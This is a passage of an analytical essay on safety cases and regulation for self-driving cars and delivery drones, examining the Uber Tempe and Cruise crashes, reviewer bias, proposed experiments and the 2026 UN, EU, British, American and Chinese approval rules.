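Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply Assurance 2.0 to a system from the British company Wayve, in which a single neural network does all the driving. One line of their argument runs from the whole car down to the staff who plan its tests:

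1. The vehicle is acceptably safe.
2. It meets all its requirements. A side claim says that these requirements are complete and correct.
3. This claim splits into three parts, covering requirements, testing and monitoring after release.
4. Within testing, the test planning is appropriate.
5. The people responsible for test planning are appropriate.
6. The evidence is the résumés of the test manager, project manager and quality lead, and a report that checks each person's qualifications and experience.

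Every step is easy to follow, but the evidence at the end says little about the car. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose 99 per cent of companies with good test planning could produce these documents, and so could 90 per cent of companies with poor planning. A reviewer who starts out 50 per cent confident in the planning should then be

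0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52 per cent

confident. A test plan that includes people crossing the road in unexpected places would be more useful. If 90 per cent of good planners would include such tests but only 20 per cent of poor ones, the reviewer's confidence should rise to about 82 per cent.

A defeater for the fourth claim might be "The plan has no tests in which someone crosses the road outside a pedestrian crossing." The authors could answer it by pointing to such tests or by adding them. They could also accept the risk, but readers of the case would then know they had.

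The worked example has no defeaters like this. Its worksheets have columns for claims, evidence and checks on the evidence, but none for doubts. Most of the checks on monitoring after release are audit reports on documented techniques, which are close to the audits that Haddon-Cave criticised. A full case would contain at least 150 parts before anyone added a doubt, so its writers might well be tempted to leave doubts out. The published table also contains a copying mistake, in which the claim about the people who run the tests names the people who set up the test environment. Chen and colleagues list the handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0, and consider their own qualitative checks insufficient for complex evidence.

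Defeaters help most when they come from someone who did not write the safety case. Authors who want to finish the case can record weak doubts they already know how to answer, which makes the document look more self-critical than it is.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's system had detected:

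| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detected her as an unknown object, which the system expected to stay still |
| 4.2 | The system classified her as a vehicle, again standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
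| 1.5 | It changed back to "other", found her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded a warning and began to slow the car |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing the road. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because of false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency.

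At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres away when the system first classified her as a bicycle. If only the delay had been removed, braking that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to less than 20 mph, provided the brakes responded at once.

The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it made of its operators.

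A safety case for this car would have contained at least two false claims. One is "The system predicts the path of anyone crossing the road ahead." The engineers who wrote the prediction software could have noticed this was false, and so could a reviewer who asked how the system handled someone crossing between junctions. The other is "The operator watches the road and brakes when the system does not." Supervisors could have checked this by watching the recordings.

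The accident is therefore no evidence that safety cases fail, and it slightly favours their defenders, because writing these claims down would have given someone a reason to check them. But Leveson's objection still applies, because an author looking for support could have cited the operators' training and the many miles without a crash without watching the recordings.

Wagner and Carlan propose attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case, a safeguard that depends less on the author's attitude. Unlike evidence, which supports a claim, an indicator is a measurement chosen to reveal when the claim may be false. Useful indicators for the Uber car would have been how often the system reclassified a tracked object and how much of each trip the operator spent looking away from the road, both of which Uber could have measured before the fatal crash.

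### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

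Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was pulling over to get out of traffic. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the system did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

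Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also investigated for Cruise, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. In several meetings, staff tried to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left the dragging out. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

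The false technical claim would have been that after a collision, the car moves to a condition of minimal risk. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but not when someone may be under the car. A hazard analyst could have found this problem by asking where a pedestrian might be after the first impact, and paramedics or firefighters would probably have pointed it out immediately. That supports Haddon-Cave's advice to involve people with practical experience.

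A safety case also includes claims about the company. Wagner and Carlan's framework has three main branches, and one is the argument that the organisations that build and operate the vehicle are safe, so that readers can trust the rest. For Cruise, the claim "The company reports accidents fully" would have been false. Many employees could have noticed, but an outside reviewer could not have known from the document. The reviewer would have needed the original recordings, and therefore the legal power to demand them.

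### How well reviewers find flaws

Both sides agree that safety cases need critical readers. The SCSC standard for Goal Structuring Notation has reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form and whether it contains enough to be judged, and only then try to defeat it.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a more specific method for robotaxis and driverless trucks. Assessors trace the developer's argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the framework by Wagner and Carlan, and evaluate the quality of the evidence in a structured way. Wagner has used the method on safety cases from several developers, who can fix gaps while they are still building the vehicle.

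Comparing a safety argument with a reviewed reference case is a good way to find missing parts, and it would have exposed Uber's lack of a safety plan. It is less likely to find a mistake that the reference case shares. For example, if nobody had thought of a person being trapped under the car, both documents would have omitted it.

There is little evidence on how many flaws reviewers catch. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues at the University of Virginia and NASA examined three real, published safety arguments and found fallacies in them. Nobody knew the total number of flaws, so the study doesn't show what share a typical reviewer would find. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that it is extremely difficult to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. It also tested whether the choice of notation affects the argument people write, but did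 not test reviewers. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, regard the risk of confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases, and point out that most other safety activities haven't been shown to be worth their cost either.

Some researchers want software to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined such methods for NASA and found that few proponents had tested them in controlled experiments and that the methods could produce implausible results. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that some experts treat a safety case as a model to compute with, while others treat it mainly as a way for people to communicate.

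Missed flaws can matter more than anything the safety case measures. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that risk estimates should include the chance that the assessment itself is wrong. Suppose a safety case supports an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

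eleven times the rate in the document. Halving the rate that the safety case supports would barely change this figure, but halving the chance of a serious mistake would cut it almost in half.

### Experiments that could settle it

On present evidence, Leveson is right that a safety case can mislead the people who write and approve it, but nobody has shown that her alternative misses fewer hazards. Experiments could test both points.

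Researchers could test whether a written safety argument helps reviewers find flaws by planting known ones in the file for a realistic vehicle. Half the reviewers would get the hazard list, test reports and written argument, and the other half would get the same file without the argument. If reviewers find 50 per cent of the flaws without the argument and 70 per cent with it, a study with about 93 reviewers in each group, each given a file with one planted flaw, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Some files should contain no serious flaw, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. A clear improvement with the argument would support its defenders, while more approvals of flawed vehicles would support Leveson.

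Her claim about authors needs a separate test. Researchers could plant hazards in a design and give it to two groups of engineers, asking one to argue that it is safe and the other to find ways it could cause harm, then compare how many of the hazards each group reports. A third group could write an Assurance 2.0 case for the same design, which would show whether having to record defeaters removes the bias or only adds paperwork.

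Real safety cases have an unknown number of flaws, but two reviewers working separately can estimate it. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 probably remain. The estimate assumes that the flaws one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. Reviewers with the same training tend to notice the same things, which makes the estimate too low, so at least one should come from outside the field, perhaps an ambulance crew.

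## What regulators should accept as proof

Regulators can't wait for such experiments, because companies already want to run driverless vehicles. A regulator can require the vehicle to pass fixed tests, judge the developer's safety case, or let the vehicle into service and monitor its safety record. Most rules in force or in preparation in 2026 combine these methods, but with very different emphasis.

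### Fixed tests with a pass mark

Every manufacturer faces the same fixed tests, and another laboratory can repeat them. Persuasive writing also has little influence on the results, which should appeal to anyone who shares Leveson's worries about safety cases.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, shows how exact a test can be. When a slower vehicle cuts in after being in view for a moment, the car must avoid hitting it if the time left before a collision is more than

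*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 m/s². For a van that is 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres.

This test covers only one manoeuvre. When the EU was drafting its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the tests mostly involved other vehicles, although the rules would also apply in cities, among pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators can add more tests, but they can never test everything that could happen in open traffic.

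A learned system makes this worse because a developer who knows the tests can train the network until it passes them, and passing is then little evidence of how it will behave in any other scene. Regulators could keep the exact scenes secret, just as developers following AMLAS don't get to see the final test data. But a manufacturer that has to certify its own cars needs to know in advance what they must do.

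### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, contain the same requirements. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict tests and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reporting, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents and reproduces the forum's minutes.

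The manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning company processes that cover the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and independent audits
- a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible
- monitoring after release, with reports to the authorities on serious events
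- a recorder in the vehicle that stores safety-related data.

SMIRK's simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. Under the requirement for credible test environments, an authority could reasonably have refused to accept the results until the team showed that this made no difference.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes two requirements from the January draft. The driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and the ADS must "aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it can't avoid. The draft set no figure for crashes per mile, missed pedestrians or stopping distance.

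UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which is the closest thing to a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies this standard, using either a model of a reference driver or a description of good driving behaviour.

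The choice of reference driver model can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s². A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 metres, but one who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. A manufacturer that chose the slower driver could count a collision here as unavoidable.

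Authorities will have to settle such questions quickly. The forum may adopt its guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after the UN expects the regulation to take effect. Assessors will also have to improvise where the regulation's requirements lack matching assessment provisions, or vice versa, gaps that Britain pointed out in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

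### Learned models and software updates

The January draft did not require any particular technology, so a neural network and a hand-written program faced the same demands. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out learning in the field for regulated safety systems. Under the paper, retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before an assessor reviews it.

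The manufacturer then releases the new version under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revised edition requires an identification number for the approved software when a vehicle is updated after registration. An inspector can use this number to check which approval a car's software belongs to.

The Netherlands wants to avoid approving every retrained model. In October 2026 it proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would regulate how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. In effect, they would give a single approval to the company's process for changing its models, and even a good process can produce a bad update. Waymo had a process for approving releases, but its cars still entered closed freeway lanes after an update meant to keep them out.

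Some new systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, and Japan has warned in a paper that investigators may be unable to reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Yet SAE International proposed in spring 2026 that, when the ADS is involved in a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer should supply a root-cause analysis and, if the ADS contributed, show that it has dealt with the cause (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). A manufacturer that uses a single model might be able to show only that the new version no longer crashes in that scene. Authorities will have to decide whether that is enough, and Japan wants them to consider specific rules for single-model systems.

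### One set of requirements under two treaties

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which member countries accept each other's approvals of a type of car without checking it again, although each keeps its own traffic law. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that does not include this mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 agreement (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

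The 1958 version is still formally a draft. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and only objections from more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13 of the 62, can stop it. All those who voted in June were in favour, so the regulation will very probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The 1998 version has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain why in writing if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into national law.

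Mutual recognition makes it riskier to rely on judgement without numerical criteria. Dutch and Japanese engineers who measure the same stopping distance should get the same answer, but they might easily disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, and the more lenient authority's approval would count in both countries. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on assessors' competence would also apply to authorities that merely receive approvals, Britain answered that they would apply only to those that grant them (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). A receiving country may therefore have nobody qualified to notice a bad decision. Its roads may also differ from those where the manufacturer collected its evidence.

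### The European Union's cap and its parking tests

The EU has had its own approval rules, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. They already contain most elements of the UN rules, including a safety management system, checks on simulation results and reporting after release. They also set parameters for traffic scenarios. The EU also allows at most 1,500 registrations a year of any one type of fully automated vehicle, as a precaution.

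The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user, but the car must pass practical tests. Testers place an object in its path behind a curve, near the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space, among other positions. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must not hit anything in its path. The approval authority sets the pass marks.

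Fixed tests suit a car park because speeds are low and the number of situations is manageable, which is also why hazard lists suited the depot vans. However, the manufacturer specifies the test object, which has to represent the smallest pedestrian or other unprotected road user that the parking system can detect and respond to. Read literally, this definition would let a car that can't detect a crawling toddler take the test with a larger dummy. If the authority notices this gap, it can close it by demanding extra scenarios.

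European authorities also consider records from the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised after testing it for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. FSD Supervised is a driver assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39* compares crash rates by type of road but does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. If drivers mostly switch the system on in easy conditions, it will look safer than it is.

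### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which is still in draft. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Before the Act, the Scottish and English Law Commissions consulted on whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three standards were too low, and others wanted a measurable standard.

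A fleet's crash record is easy to compare with that of the average driver, because police records cover drivers of every kind, but nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers. Britain chose the careful driver as its standard, which is more demanding but harder to check against a fleet's record. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, which addresses a weakness that the Cruise accident exposed.

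In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without federal approval before sale. Federal law requires NHTSA's safety standards to be specific and objective, which would make it hard to use "no unreasonable risk" as a standard. Existing standards mostly concern equipment, so a car can meet all of them and still drive badly. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined 81 of these standards for problems that new vehicle designs would face. The changes NHTSA planned for 2026 also concern equipment, such as gear selection, windscreen wipers and lamps in vehicles without a driver's controls.

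NHTSA's guidance on driving safety is voluntary. The agency is collecting comments from July 2026 to July 2027 on an update that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and work zones. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

For now, the American system depends mainly on measures taken after release, such as crash reports, recalls and state permits like the one California restricted for Waymo, so the quality of reporting is critical. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its crash-reporting programme for three years with lighter requirements, which it said would focus the programme on the most safety-critical information. If the lighter reports leave out near misses and rule violations, regulators will lose the earliest warnings.

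China's representative told the UN group that the country's national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. The mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 covers level 3 systems, which can ask a human to take over, and level 4 systems, which do not need a human to take over within the operating conditions they are designed for. If nobody takes over from a level 3 system, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

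| Rules | Who decides before release | What carries most weight | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority in any member country | Safety management, safety case and monitoring | Expected in force in January 2027 |
| EU 2022/1426 | An approval authority in an EU country | The same kinds of evidence, plus set scenarios | In force, with a cap except for parking |
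| Britain | The government | Comparison with a careful and competent driver | Safety principles in draft |
| United States | The manufacturer, though some states require permits | Self-certification, then recalls | Voluntary guidance under revision |
| China | The government | A mandatory standard with detailed requirements | Applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |

### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 add

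Authorities judging a safety case can consult UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases for autonomous products. It lists many topics that the case must address, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby. Developers can decide that a topic does not apply, but for many topics they have to explain why. An assessor can use the lists like the prompts in a hazard analysis, to find what the developer forgot. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, but it doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

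ISO/TS 5083 is closer to a guide for building the vehicle. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it covers design, verification, validation and post-release activities for level 3 and level 4 systems. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, which includes much of the current generation of robotaxis.

Neither document specifies when an authority should grant approval. A manufacturer could follow both and still choose a reference driver who reacts slowly. But they make it less likely that two authorities will assess entirely different things, which is useful when authorities recognise each other's approvals.

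### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

European rules sort drone flights by risk. In the lowest-risk category, "open", the pilot must normally keep the drone in sight. The parcel drone would fall into the "specific" category, where operators usually need an authorisation based on a SORA assessment. A declaration under a standard scenario can be enough for short flights that use observers and stay over ground the operator keeps clear of outsiders. As the SORA level rises, the authorities rely less on declarations. EASA verifies the drone's design at level IV, and levels V and VI require full certification.

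European rules treat a flight as autonomous if the remote pilot can't intervene, whether or not the drone uses learned software. The definition therefore includes a drone that runs a hand-written program with no link to a pilot, but excludes one with a learned detector and a pilot who can intervene. Autonomous flights are banned in the open category but allowed in the others, where authorities can check the technology more thoroughly. EASA's guidance on learning assurance does not yet cover drones that decide without human oversight, so authorities have no settled method for assessing a learned system that flies this way.

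In the United States, small operators have needed FAA waivers to fly drones out of sight, and delivery companies have also needed air-carrier certificates. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted, and operators would need a permit or certificate, depending on the scale and risk of their flights. For learned functions, the hard part would then be setting the standards. ED-324/ARP6983 is unfinished, though ASTM F3269 already gives manufacturers a way to put a monitor around a learned component.

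The FAA also certified the Matternet M2 delivery drone in 2022 largely by testing the aircraft as a whole. The manufacturer had to show in flight tests that the drone was durable and reliable, and that it did not lose control or leave its permitted area. The same tests apply whether the software is learned or hand-written, and this is probably the purest use of a fixed test for such aircraft. But a flight-test programme of practical length can rule out only fairly frequent failures, and only in conditions like those of the test.

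### Eriksson's objection

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that Europe has moved the experiment onto public roads. He accepts that traditional vehicle regulation can't certify autonomous vehicles, because nobody can fully inspect their behaviour in a laboratory. He examines how Regulation 2022/1426 addresses this by restricting where the vehicle may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of the workings of its parts, and relying on road testing and surveillance after sale, so that testing never really ends. He concludes that approval leaves the uncertainty unresolved, and that the public have become subjects in the experiment.

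Regulators can argue that no laboratory test could replace driving on public roads. Developers can't drive 275 million miles on a test track, and a simulator is credible only if someone has compared it with real traffic. Refusing approval until no uncertainty remains would also leave people exposed to human drivers, who have a far worse safety record than Waymo's cars on the same streets.

The EU's cap still allows a large experiment. Suppose a company registers 1,500 robotaxis of one type and each drives 60,000 miles a year, or 90 million miles in total. At the rates in Waymo's American comparison, human drivers would be in about 340 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars in about 60. One year is enough to compare injuries, but not deaths, since human drivers would cause only about one. If the authority has misjudged the safety case, hundreds of people could be hurt in that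 year.

Unlike passengers, pedestrians can't choose whether to take part when an autonomous fleet is deployed. Medicine deals with a similar problem by requiring a plan before a trial begins, including a rule for stopping it, and authorities could do the same for these fleets. If a safety case predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the authority could suspend the approval after 14 such crashes in the first 10 million miles. The chance of reaching that number would be less than 1 per cent for a fleet as safe as predicted and about 94 per cent for one three times as dangerous.

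A stopping rule works only if the authority learns of the crashes. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026), Antonio Avenoso, who heads ETSC, warns that Europe's monitoring has not kept pace with assisted driving. If monitoring of driverless cars is no better, Eriksson's criticism becomes much stronger, because the public will bear the risk of an experiment whose results nobody properly collects. The criticism is also stronger in the United States, where no federal authority examines the vehicle first.

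### What the first approvals could show

None of the three kinds of proof can yet replace the others for open roads. Fixed tests make a good minimum, because no car should fail a foreseeable scene. The safety case has to cover the rest, and the record should determine how quickly the fleet may grow. The first approvals under Regulation No. 185 could show whether this balance is right.

Authorities could review every serious event reported after release to find out why they hadn't caught the problem earlier. A standard test might have revealed it, the safety case might have contained a false claim that the assessor accepted, or nobody might have thought of the situation. Waymo's failures with school buses and closed lanes look like cases for standard tests, since testers can put a bus with flashing lights or a row of cones on a track. Sorting 100 events would show the share of each kind to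 within about 10 percentage points. If standard tests could have caught most of the events, regulators should write more tests. If many involved false claims, assessors are too easily persuaded. Many unforeseen situations would justify smaller first fleets.

Mutual recognition needs its own check, such as having two authorities assess the same safety cases without seeing each other's conclusions. If they agreed on all of the first 20, they would probably disagree on fewer than 14 per cent of cases overall. Frequent disagreement would be a strong reason to add numerical limits.

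Regulators could also find out whether near misses predict crashes well enough to shorten the wait for evidence. The European Commission has tested possible indicators on American records of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Driverless cars may crash for different reasons, so the tests need to be repeated with their data. The authorities should receive those data under the new reporting duty, but outside researchers can check the results only if the authorities publish the data.
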